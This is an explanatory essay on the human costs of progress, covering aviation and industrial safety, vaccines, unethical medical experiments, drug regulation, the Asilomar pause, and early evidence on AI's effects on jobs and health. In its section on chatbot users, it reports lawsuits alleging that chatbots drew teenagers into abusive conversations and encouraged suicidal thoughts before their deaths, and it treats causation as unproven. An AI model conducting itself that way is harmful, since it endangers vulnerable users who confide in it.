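| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
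| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell from one death per 350,000 boardings to one per 13.7 million, a drop of 97 per cent, or a factor of 39. On average, it halved about every nine years. With 4 billion boardings a year, the old rate would mean about 11,400 deaths annually and the new one about 290. Barnett credits better equipment, such as collision warning systems, as well as training and the work of regulators and accident investigators.

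Fortune (2025) repeated these figures after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Two larger disasters have happened since the study's data ended. A Jeju Air crash in South Korea killed 175 passengers in December 2024, and an Air India crash killed 229 passengers in June 2025. Two crashes of that size within two years do not reverse the worldwide trend, since even the 2018–22 rate implies about 580 deaths over two years.

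The method works less well for harms that are hard to trace. In a separate estimate, Barnett and Reig Torra found that people catching Covid-19 on planes led to about 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people whom passengers later infected. That is more than three times the number who died in crashes and attacks from 2018 to 2022. Investigators can list the victims of a crash within days, but nobody could tell which Covid-19 deaths resulted from a particular flight.

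### Does safety have to wait for growth?

A defender of the historical claim could accept all these comparisons and still argue that only rich societies can afford safety, so the dangerous decades were necessary to produce the wealth that later paid for guards, inspectors and drains. HumanProgress cites 2014 figures that fit this argument. Manufacturing killed 3.8 of every 100,000 workers in high-income countries and 21.1 in Africa. Money also mattered in Panama, where a poorer government might not have paid for 1,600 miles of drains.

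If income were the main explanation, countries with similar incomes should have similar death rates. By the usual estimates, Britain and the United States had roughly the same income per person in 1900, and American wages were higher, yet American railway workers were killed on the job at nearly three times the British rate. A gap of that size still existed in 2010, when the United States was the richer country. American workers died at three times the British rate that year, according to ISHN's *Study* (2013), a trade-press account of research by John Mendeloff and Laura Staetsky. *Occupational fatality risks in the United States and the United Kingdom* (2014), their paper, compared deaths at work, leaving out road crashes and violence. Some of the difference may come from the mix of jobs, but Americans could have afforded British precautions.

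Poorer countries have sometimes been the safer ones. Finland banned white phosphorus matches 38 years before Britain did, although it was much poorer than Britain at the time. In aviation, Barnett and Reig Torra found that a group of rich countries including the United States and a second group including India, Brazil and the Philippines had the same risk in 2018–22, about one death per 80 million boardings. The second group matched the first partly by luck. Only seven accidents killed passengers in the two groups combined, and the later Jeju Air and Air India crashes, both in the second group, each killed more passengers than all seven together.

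The remaining countries, most of them poorer, had about one death per 2.2 million boardings, 36.5 times the risk in the first group. They fly similar kinds of aircraft, so much of that gap is avoidable. But their passengers were about six times safer than the average passenger worldwide in 1968–77. MIT News reports that the higher-risk countries are also safer now than the leading countries were a few decades ago. They achieved this without first growing as rich as those countries, because they could buy aircraft and copy procedures that already included the lessons of earlier crashes.

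Precautions can also pay for themselves. Automatic couplers and air brakes made freight trains more productive. Gorgas estimated that sanitation saved the canal project $80 million, half of it by reducing the number of sick workers who needed care. His estimate assumes that 30 per cent of the workforce would otherwise have been ill on any given day. That is partly a guess, but having far fewer sick workers must have saved a good deal. Growth makes some precautions easier to afford, but it explains less about why some countries delayed precautions that others with the same or lower incomes had already adopted.

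### Which deaths taught the lesson

The strongest case for calling a death necessary is that it taught people something they could not have learned otherwise. The first Comet disaster comes close, because engineers knew that metal could fatigue but had underestimated how quickly it would happen in a pressurised cabin. However, they could have learned this without a crash by testing a cabin in a water tank, as investigators later did.

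The second disaster is harder to excuse because the airline resumed flights before investigators had found the cause of the first. After the January crash, it grounded its Comets, modified them, and returned them to service in March. Another Comet broke up in April, killing 21 people.

The French deaths in Panama were different again, because doctors in the 1880s did not know how to prevent yellow fever. In *Sanitary Work on the Isthmus of Panama During the Last Three Years* (1907), Gorgas doubted that the Americans would have done any better without the discovery that mosquitoes spread disease. That discovery came from research in India and Cuba, not from the French deaths, and since the French project failed, most of those deaths did not contribute to a finished canal either. The company could have avoided them only by giving up or waiting some twenty years, and it had no way of knowing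 that waiting would help.

By 1904 the Americans did have the knowledge, but some of their officials refused to use it. The canal commission thought Gorgas's requests for supplies extravagant. In June 1905, during a yellow fever epidemic, the governor and the chief engineer asked Washington to replace him with someone of "more practical views". President Theodore Roosevelt, who knew about the results in Havana, refused and ordered them to support Gorgas. If the commission had fully supported him from the start, at least some of the people who died of yellow fever could have lived.

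Deaths can also change politics without teaching engineers much. The US Bureau of Mines, founded in 1910, spent three decades developing ways to prevent explosions in coal mines, but Congress did not authorise federal inspections until 1941, after six blasts had killed 276 miners in one year. Legislators often ignore a danger until it kills many people at once, but that does not make the deaths necessary. Finland did not need Britain's phossy jaw cases to ban the matches, and nothing about coal mining prevented Congress from sending inspectors in 1939.

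## Case histories from medicine and science

Several great medical advances caused few deaths, but medicine also has a long record of failed treatments and cruel experiments. This history raises the question of how much of the harm was necessary for the advances.

### Large benefits with little harm

Smallpox killed 25 to 30 per cent of the people who caught its severe form, as Weiss and Esparza (2015) report in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*. Before the vaccine, people protected themselves by variolation. A doctor scratched material from a smallpox patient's sores into a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a mild illness and then immunity. About 2 per cent of variolated people died, though better technique later cut this to around 0.3 per cent. Variolated people could also infect others and start epidemics, as Tschiggerl (2026) notes in *Conspiracy theories, science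 denial, and smallpox*.

In 1796 the English country doctor Edward Jenner replaced the smallpox material used in variolation with cowpox, a milder infection that also protects against smallpox but cannot start a smallpox outbreak. Pearson's *On the Progress of the Variolæ Vaccinæ* (1799) reported that about one in 2,000 people had died after the new procedure, compared with one in 200 after variolation. For more recent vaccines, *Frequency of Adverse Events after Vaccination with Different Vaccinia Strains* (Kretzschmar, Wallinga and colleagues, 2006) pooled studies from 1958 onwards and found that the risk of adverse events depended on the strain of virus.

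| | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|
| Catching severe smallpox | 250,000–300,000 |
| Variolation, early | 20,000 |
| Variolation, later | 3,000 |
| Vaccination, 1799 | 500 |
| Vaccination, from 1958 | 1.4–55 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of variolation, because not everyone caught smallpox. But Our World in Data's *Smallpox* attributes about 7 per cent of all deaths in London before the vaccine to the disease, so a Londoner's lifetime risk of dying from it was very roughly 70,000 in a million. Even early variolation was much safer than that for the patient, though it could spread smallpox to others. The figures for modern vaccines are uncertain too. The deadliest vaccine strain killed an estimated 55 people per million, but the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 207. Even 207 is less than a tenth of the risk from variolation at its safest.

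Vaccination also sometimes spread syphilis, because doctors often passed the vaccine from one person's arm to the next. Jenner's first test subject was an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, whom he deliberately exposed to smallpox after vaccinating him. Tschiggerl calls this decidedly unethical by today's standards. Weiss and Esparza are more forgiving because the exposure was an ordinary variolation, then the best protection available, so Phipps ran a risk that many parents chose for their children. The English variolation trials of the 1720s are harder to defend. Doctors used orphans, as well as prisoners who faced execution if they refused.

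Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, by one estimate that Our World in Data cites. They died more than a hundred years after Jenner's discovery, mostly because vaccination had not reached enough people, so inventing it did not require their deaths. The last natural case was in 1977. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination against 14 other diseases has prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, compared with a modelled world without vaccines.

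The benefits of sanitation are harder to measure because towns built sewers and waterworks gradually, while much else was improving. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, used spending records to estimate how much sewerage and water equipment 16 large English towns had at different dates, and compared this with their death rates. Sewers alone accounted for about 13 per cent of the fall in mortality between 1880 and 1909, and they reduced deaths more in towns that had also invested in water. Using similar records, one historian credited public health spending with up to 60 per cent of the urban decline between 1861 and 1900, while two others found no clear link, since death rates also fell in the countryside.

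American researchers disagree just as much. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) challenged Cutler and Miller's original estimate of how much water filtration reduced deaths. They found that filtration cut infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent and that sewage treatment and some other measures made no detectable difference. Cutler and Miller (2022) have since corrected mistakes in their earlier data and still attribute 38 per cent of the fall in deaths in their sample of cities to filtration. *Racial Inequality in the Prime of Life* notes, however, that the two teams' estimates of how much filtration reduced typhoid are nearly identical.

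Oral rehydration therapy is a simpler case. Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salt, and in the early 1960s the standard treatment was to replace them through a drip, which poor countries could rarely provide for everyone. Patients can drink the replacement instead if it contains sugar, which helps the gut absorb salt and water. In the first successful study, doctors measured how much fluid each patient lost over several hours and gave the patient the same amount to drink over the next few hours. According to *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera*, skilled researchers had missed this method partly because they overestimated how much patients would vomit.

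In 1971 millions of people fled the war in what is now Bangladesh, and cholera broke out in the refugee camps. At Bangaon in India, Dilip Mahalanabis was running out of intravenous fluid. *Dr. Dilip Mahalanabis (1934-2022)* describes how he let people with no medical training give patients a rehydration drink, a practice other doctors had warned against. Deaths fell from about 40 per cent of patients to 3 per cent, according to *From Cholera to Burns*.

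Estimates of the lives this treatment has saved range from 50 million in The New York Times' *Richard A. Cash, Who Saved Millions From Dehydration, Dies at 83* (2024) to 82 million from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, with Silberner (2025), in the medical journal BMJ, giving 70 million. Nobody can count these lives directly, and any estimate depends on how many children would have died without the drink. But Bollyky (2022), in *Oral Rehydration Salts, Cholera, and the Unfinished Urban Health Agenda*, cites a World Health Organization estimate that diarrhoea was killing at least five million children a year in the 1970s, so at least the lowest figure is plausible. An advance that saved 50 million lives is surely a great one, and its human cost was tiny in comparison.

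### Failures that taught something

In April 1955 the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Manufacturers made it by growing dangerous poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde, but Cutter Laboratories, a small family firm, failed to kill all the virus in several batches. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that about 120,000 doses contained live virus. At least 220,000 people were exposed, 100,000 of them in the vaccinated children's households. The virus severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Other counts differ a little, and *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the number of permanently disabled people at 200.

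The cause was fairly easy to trace. Idaho, which had used a lot of Cutter's vaccine, had 88 polio cases between April and June instead of the usual 11 or so, and the paralysis typically began in the arm that had received the injection. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the incident, Treanor (2006) blames a combination of failures, including the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process used to kill the virus. The disaster led to the modern federal rules for making vaccines, according to *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs*.

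Regulators learned from these injuries, but they could have learned the same thing from tests on monkeys. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, tested samples of Cutter's vaccine on monkeys, saw some of them become paralysed, and warned her superiors. Developing the polio vaccine therefore did not require the harm that Cutter's batches caused. The vaccine was still well worth having, since polio had paralysed about 21,000 Americans in 1952 alone.

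Thalidomide did far more damage. A German company began selling it in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and it was soon on sale in more than 40 countries, according to CEI's *Deadly Overcaution*. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects, often very short arms or legs, after their mothers took it early in pregnancy. Doctors learned that a drug that was harmless to adults could severely harm a foetus. Later experiments on pregnant rabbits produced similar defects, so animal tests could have revealed the danger without human victims, although tests on rats might have missed it.

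Thalidomide harmed few people in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and the company never got permission to sell the drug there as a sedative. Most of the American victims were exposed through samples that the company had given to doctors.

In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, as well as that they were safe. Thalidomide was an odd reason to add this requirement, because it worked quite well as a sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the US market under the old safety rules.

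### Experiments that science did not need

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying syphilis in black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 399 men with the disease and 201 without. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not ask for informed consent. According to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*, they withheld treatment for decades, even after it was easily available, and stopped only in 1972, after newspaper reports.

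The Tuskegee study could have yielded very little that was useful. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* explains that the doctors first treated patients, then switched to observing untreated syphilis when the money ran short. They modelled the new plan on research in Oslo, which had already described what happened to untreated patients at a time when mercury was the only treatment available. Once penicillin could cure syphilis, there was hardly any medical reason to learn more about the untreated disease. The researchers also did not hide what they were doing. ZME Science points out that they published results in medical journals from 1936, including a 1955 article on deaths from advanced syphilis.

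Tuskegee was an extreme case of a common practice. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of unethical research, much of it by respected doctors at leading institutions. In one study, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with throat infections, although they knew it could prevent rheumatic fever. In another, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were.

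Some of Beecher's examples did produce useful science. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. They learned that there were at least two kinds of the disease, and their work contributed to a vaccine against one of them. But many children at Willowbrook caught hepatitis anyway because the place was crowded and dirty, and researchers could have studied those infections instead. They could also have asked adults to volunteer. Deliberately infecting children may have sped up the research, but it is difficult to argue that a hepatitis vaccine depended on it.

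### Whether consent rules slowed discovery

If medicine had needed unwilling subjects, discovery should have slowed once researchers had to ask permission. New drugs did become rarer in the United States after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a law passed that year cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16 (Mulligan, *Peltzman Revisited*, 2021). The number also fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain, which suggests that the cause was specific to the United States.

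This is poor evidence against consent rules, though. The decline began in 1963, but the government didn't require committees to review the ethics of research until 1966, and Congress strengthened the rules in 1974 because of Tuskegee. The 1962 law did require doctors testing new drugs to get consent, unless they thought it impractical or bad for the patient. Peltzman attributed the decline to the requirement to prove that a drug worked. Meeting that requirement was much more expensive than getting consent, since it often meant large trials lasting years.

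Later experience also suggests that requiring consent didn't slow research much. In 2020 companies developed Covid-19 vaccines, tested them on tens of thousands of consenting volunteers, and had them in use within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence. Recruiting volunteers still takes time, and some experiments never happen because nobody would agree to them. Rich countries adopted similar consent rules at roughly the same time, so there is no good comparison with one that didn't. The limited evidence gives little support to the idea that doctors needed to deceive their patients.

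### What caution costs

Caution in approving drugs can also cause deaths. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year and regulators take an unnecessary extra year to approve it, about 10,000 people die who could have lived. These deaths are easy to overlook because the patients die of their disease, and few of their families know that a treatment was waiting for approval.

Most attempts to count deaths from delayed drug approval multiply the lives a drug saves each year by the years of delay. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, reports that about 30,000 Americans may have died because the FDA approved beta blockers, a type of heart drug, three years later than Britain did. A column in The Patriot Post (2011) suggests that as many as 100,000 people may have died of second heart attacks while a drug awaited approval. It also cites Sam Kazman, a critic of the FDA, who estimated that 3,000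 people died prematurely during the more than three years the agency took to approve interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer. Kazman assumed that the drug would have helped 10 per cent of the patients who died.

Kazman's figure implies that about 30,000 patients died during the delay. In trials, the drug killed 5 per cent of the people who took it. If all 30,000 had taken it, it would have helped 3,000 and killed 1,500. Those 1,500 were already dying and would have lost less time than some of the 3,000 would have gained, but an estimate that leaves out their deaths makes the delay look worse than it was.

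Estimates of the deaths caused by drug regulation come mostly from people who want weaker regulation. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), for example, says that it is difficult to estimate how many people have died because of the 1962 rules, but that it would be better to reduce or eliminate FDA regulation for all drugs. Its examples, like those in the other estimates, are drugs that turned out to work. A fair count would also include the harmful drugs that regulators kept off the market, but nobody knows how many there were. Even the campaign group Free the People cites research by Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard suggesting that drugs approved faster are more likely to need new safety warnings later. Kesselheim considers the extra risk reasonable for a promising drug that treats a life-threatening condition.

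Peltzman tried to allow for the benefits of the 1962 law, which was meant to keep useless drugs off the market. A fall in new drugs might therefore have been a success, but he found that drugs the American Medical Association judged ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. He concluded that the law's net effect on patients was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their spending on medicines. Mulligan adds that people waiting for an approved treatment may try unproven and possibly harmful remedies that the FDA does not control.

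These arguments have some force even if the death tolls are unreliable. They imply that the safest pace of drug approval is too fast to keep out every harmful drug, so some patients will suffer from treatments that regulators were right to allow. In that limited sense, medical progress does require some human harm. The harm is far smaller than in abuses like the Tuskegee study, and patients can accept or refuse the risk.

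### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) traces the first alarm to this proposal. Other scientists feared that an escaped strain might spread cancer, and Berg called off the experiment.

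The technique soon became much easier, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met with lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar in California, and the scientists agreed to resume the work under safety rules. The rules were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and still prohibited a few altogether. The National Institutes of Health made them a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

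The pause lasted about seven months and did not hold the field back for long. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, which went on sale in 1982. Until then people with diabetes had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle.

Some scientists thought the whole exercise was a mistake. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind and voted against the conference's final statement. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, reports complaints that the process needlessly frightened the public and that a small group used it to promote itself. Grace judges that the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Altered bacteria tended to be weak, and organisms often exchange DNA in nature, though nobody at Asilomar knew that. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

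Grace replies that people can reasonably guard against a disaster they think unlikely if it would be bad enough. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975. If the danger seemed real at the time, a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice. But because there was little or no danger, Asilomar is not evidence that such precautions would have averted a disaster. The weakened bacteria that researchers developed for safety were hardier than the researchers had believed. And if some organism escaped every month, halving the rate of escape would halve the harm from a stomach bug, but it would delay the escape of an organism that could destroy civilisation by only about a month.

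We also don't know what the scientists would have done if the risk had looked worse. Many of them wanted to get back to work and avoid government regulation. They gave up some experiments for seven months, which is much easier than abandoning a field.

### Health and production

Manheim suggested that directly beneficial technologies such as vaccines tend to help people immediately, while those that change production or strengthen the powerful tend to do harm first. Smallpox vaccination and oral rehydration are good examples of the first kind, and farming and the power loom of the second. Sewers fit this division less neatly. *Water and Filth* describes how people in American cities washed their waste into sewers, and how towns downstream could end up drinking that waste where the sewers emptied into rivers.

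Other cases count against the hypothesis. Thalidomide was a medicine, and its harm came first. Recombinant DNA changed how companies produce drugs, apparently without the outbreaks that people feared. Electrification transformed production at a time when American workers did well. Nuclear physics led to both radiotherapy and the atomic bomb, so it belongs in both groups. People can also use knowledge about disease as a weapon. In 1763 the British commander Jeffrey Amherst approved a plan to infect Native Americans with smallpox through contaminated blankets.

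The comparison is also biased in medicine's favour. A treatment usually counts as an advance only if it turns out to help patients, so thalidomide is left off lists of great medical advances. But a loom that makes cloth cheaply counts as an advance whatever happens to the weavers. Medical advances will therefore look less harmful than industrial ones even if new medicines and new machines are equally likely to hurt people.

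Part of the difference may come from who takes the risk. A patient who tries a new drug usually hopes to benefit from it and can stop if it makes things worse. A mill owner who buys a power loom gets the profit while other people lose their jobs. This would explain why Tuskegee did so much harm although it was medical research: the men took the risk without knowing enough to refuse, and any benefit would have gone to others. It would also explain why buying a washing machine was unlikely to ruin a household. Whether the people at risk stand to gain and can refuse seems to predict early harm better than whether the technology is medical.

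That idea comes from a few well-known cases, however, and needs a better test. Smallpox vaccination is enough to refute "always", but hand-picked cases cannot establish what "usually" happens. If 80 of 100 great advances had done serious harm at first, a writer could fill a book with true stories about only those 80 or only the other 20.

To test whether great advances usually cause serious harm, researchers would have to define both, list every advance that qualifies, and only then look at what each one did. This is feasible for drugs, because regulators keep complete lists. Free the People reports that in most of the years it looked at, the FDA withdrew no approved drugs for being unsafe or ineffective, and never withdrew more than three in a year. But these drugs had already passed the FDA's review, so the figures don't show how often new drugs would do harm without it. Even a complete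 list of changes as large as farming or industrialisation would be too short to support a firm conclusion.

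## Costs and benefits of AI recorded so far

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, to the general public. Researchers have about four years of data on its effects. Like earlier technologies, AI could cause lost livelihoods, harmful working conditions and deaths, but most measurements so far concern jobs.

### Fewer openings for young workers

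*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how far a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over their tasks.

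Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

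The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Those already in work became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a similar finding from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US: the missing office workers are "not being hired in the first place".

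This kind of loss is easy to overlook because layoff counts don't include people who were never hired. Britain's handloom weavers were already in their trade when their pay collapsed, whereas AI seems so far to have mostly affected people trying to enter an occupation.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors, which may explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay within exposed occupations. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers graduates' average earnings without affecting programmers' pay. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares some of these graduates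 to people who graduate in a major recession.

### Why the studies disagree

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so a gap between them may not be due to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation of the ADP figures flawed and, like other researchers, pointed to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows the resulting gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

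| Adjustment | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Scope for working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, though the measure of sensitivity comes from earlier rate changes that mostly affected goods-producing industries, and it may not suit office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap. This is hard to interpret because AI is good at the written-down knowledge that people learn at university. If graduates are struggling because of AI, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, but if they are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could plausibly be due to chance.

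The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in a national survey, and the survey result was compatible with no gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the research, that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

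Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left their jobs. The agency used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and compared six-month periods before and after ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI, from 4 to 3.3 per cent, than in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people, where it fell from 3.2 to 3 per cent.

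The wider age range may hide part of any effect. In the American data, the gap for people aged 26 to 30 was only about 5 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Canada also had its own shocks, including American tariffs and large changes in immigration. But the Canadian evidence is mixed. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people's chances of finding work in highly exposed occupations had fallen since 2019, relative to occupations with low exposure. Its comparison begins before the pandemic and measures those chances, while Statistics Canada measured hiring.

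French results are closer to the American ones. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that the total effect on employment is still impossible to determine because firms have used AI only modestly and for a short time.

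The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US used a different baseline, the growth of American white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019. They estimated that if this growth had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs instead of 31.9 million. Of the 1.5 million missing jobs, about 700,000 were lost after April 2023 and the rest were never added. This method doesn't compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, so it cannot separate AI's effect from other causes. Irwin and Brown mention interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

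In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found almost the reverse of the ADP result. They compared 321 occupations before and after 2023, measuring exposure by what people asked the AI model Claude to do. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. Because they looked at occupations as a whole, they could easily have missed a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain. ADP's figures leave out bonuses, but Edlich and Slok found the largest losses among the lowest earners, for whom bonuses matter least.

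None of these studies finds that AI has reduced employment across a whole economy. There is better evidence, though far from conclusive, that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career. AI probably explains part of the American gap, because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

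That difference may arise because some work, such as answering routine customer enquiries, is easier to automate, so employers might not be able to avoid the losses by using AI in a more helpful way. Even then, as with the weavers, other people can reduce the hardship. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, has proposed spending some of the revenue from AI on jobs in care, education and public services.

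### Output and pay

White-collar industries in the United States have kept increasing their output while employing fewer people, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). This raises the question of whether another Engels' pause has begun.

The figures for the whole American economy only partly resemble one. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A fall in this share means that pay has grown more slowly than output, measured in the same prices. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, which is close to the average rise since the Second World War. Labour's share had also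 been falling slowly since about 2000, so AI cannot have started the decline.

Gross income also includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Computer chips become obsolete within a few years, so a boom in data centres can lower labour's share of gross income even if shareholders gain little.

Prices also affect who benefits. In Crafts's account of industrial Britain, much of the gain from mechanisation went to people who bought cheaper cloth. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, two-thirds used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and slightly fewer jobs, but they did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If the firms are right, their customers will gain less than buyers of cloth did, and more of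 the benefit will go to owners or to the workers who remain.

### Data workers and chatbot users

AI companies also rely on people to label the text and images that models learn from. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had used workers in Kenya to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for a filter that would keep such material away from users. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, though Sama said this also had to cover its other costs.

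Evidence on the psychological effects is stronger for social media moderators, who do similar work. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated content for Facebook. They were suing Facebook's owner and had volunteered for assessment, so they may have been worse affected than their colleagues, and we can't infer from their diagnoses how common the disorder is among moderators or data labellers in general.

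Someone may have had to read some disturbing text to build the filter, but the low pay was not necessary. Time reported that OpenAI's contracts with Sama for this work were worth about $200,000 in total, so even doubling that would have cost little compared with developing ChatGPT. The companies could also have paid for shorter shifts and better counselling.

Some families say chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talked to invented companions, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about killing himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

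Nobody disputes that both boys had long conversations with chatbots before they died, but whether the chatbots caused their deaths is much less certain. In Garcia's case, a judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, ruling only that they would be legally valid if her allegations were true. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established the cause. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Some of them would have been at risk without a chatbot, and some may have received help from one. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk overall, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use them.

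If the allegations are true, the companies could have prevented at least some of the harm without giving up the technology. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its companions but still allowed them for adults. The company could have imposed this limit before it let teenagers use the service.

### Benefits in tests and in use

AI has outperformed physicians in some tests of medical diagnosis. In a study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

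These differences are large enough to matter a great deal if they carry over to hospitals. But a correct diagnosis saves a life only if the patient has a treatable disease, would otherwise have been misdiagnosed, and gets treatment in time. The study had no real patients, so we can't use its results to calculate how many lives were saved.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. The 2025 results showed that AI support increased cancer detection by 29 per cent and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The extra detections cannot be counted as lives saved, because some of those cancers might never have harmed the women who had them.

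Forecasters already use AI to predict hurricanes. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. An extra day of warning could save many lives if officials use it to order an evacuation and people can leave. To estimate how many, researchers would have to work out who would have stayed in the storm's path with the older forecast.

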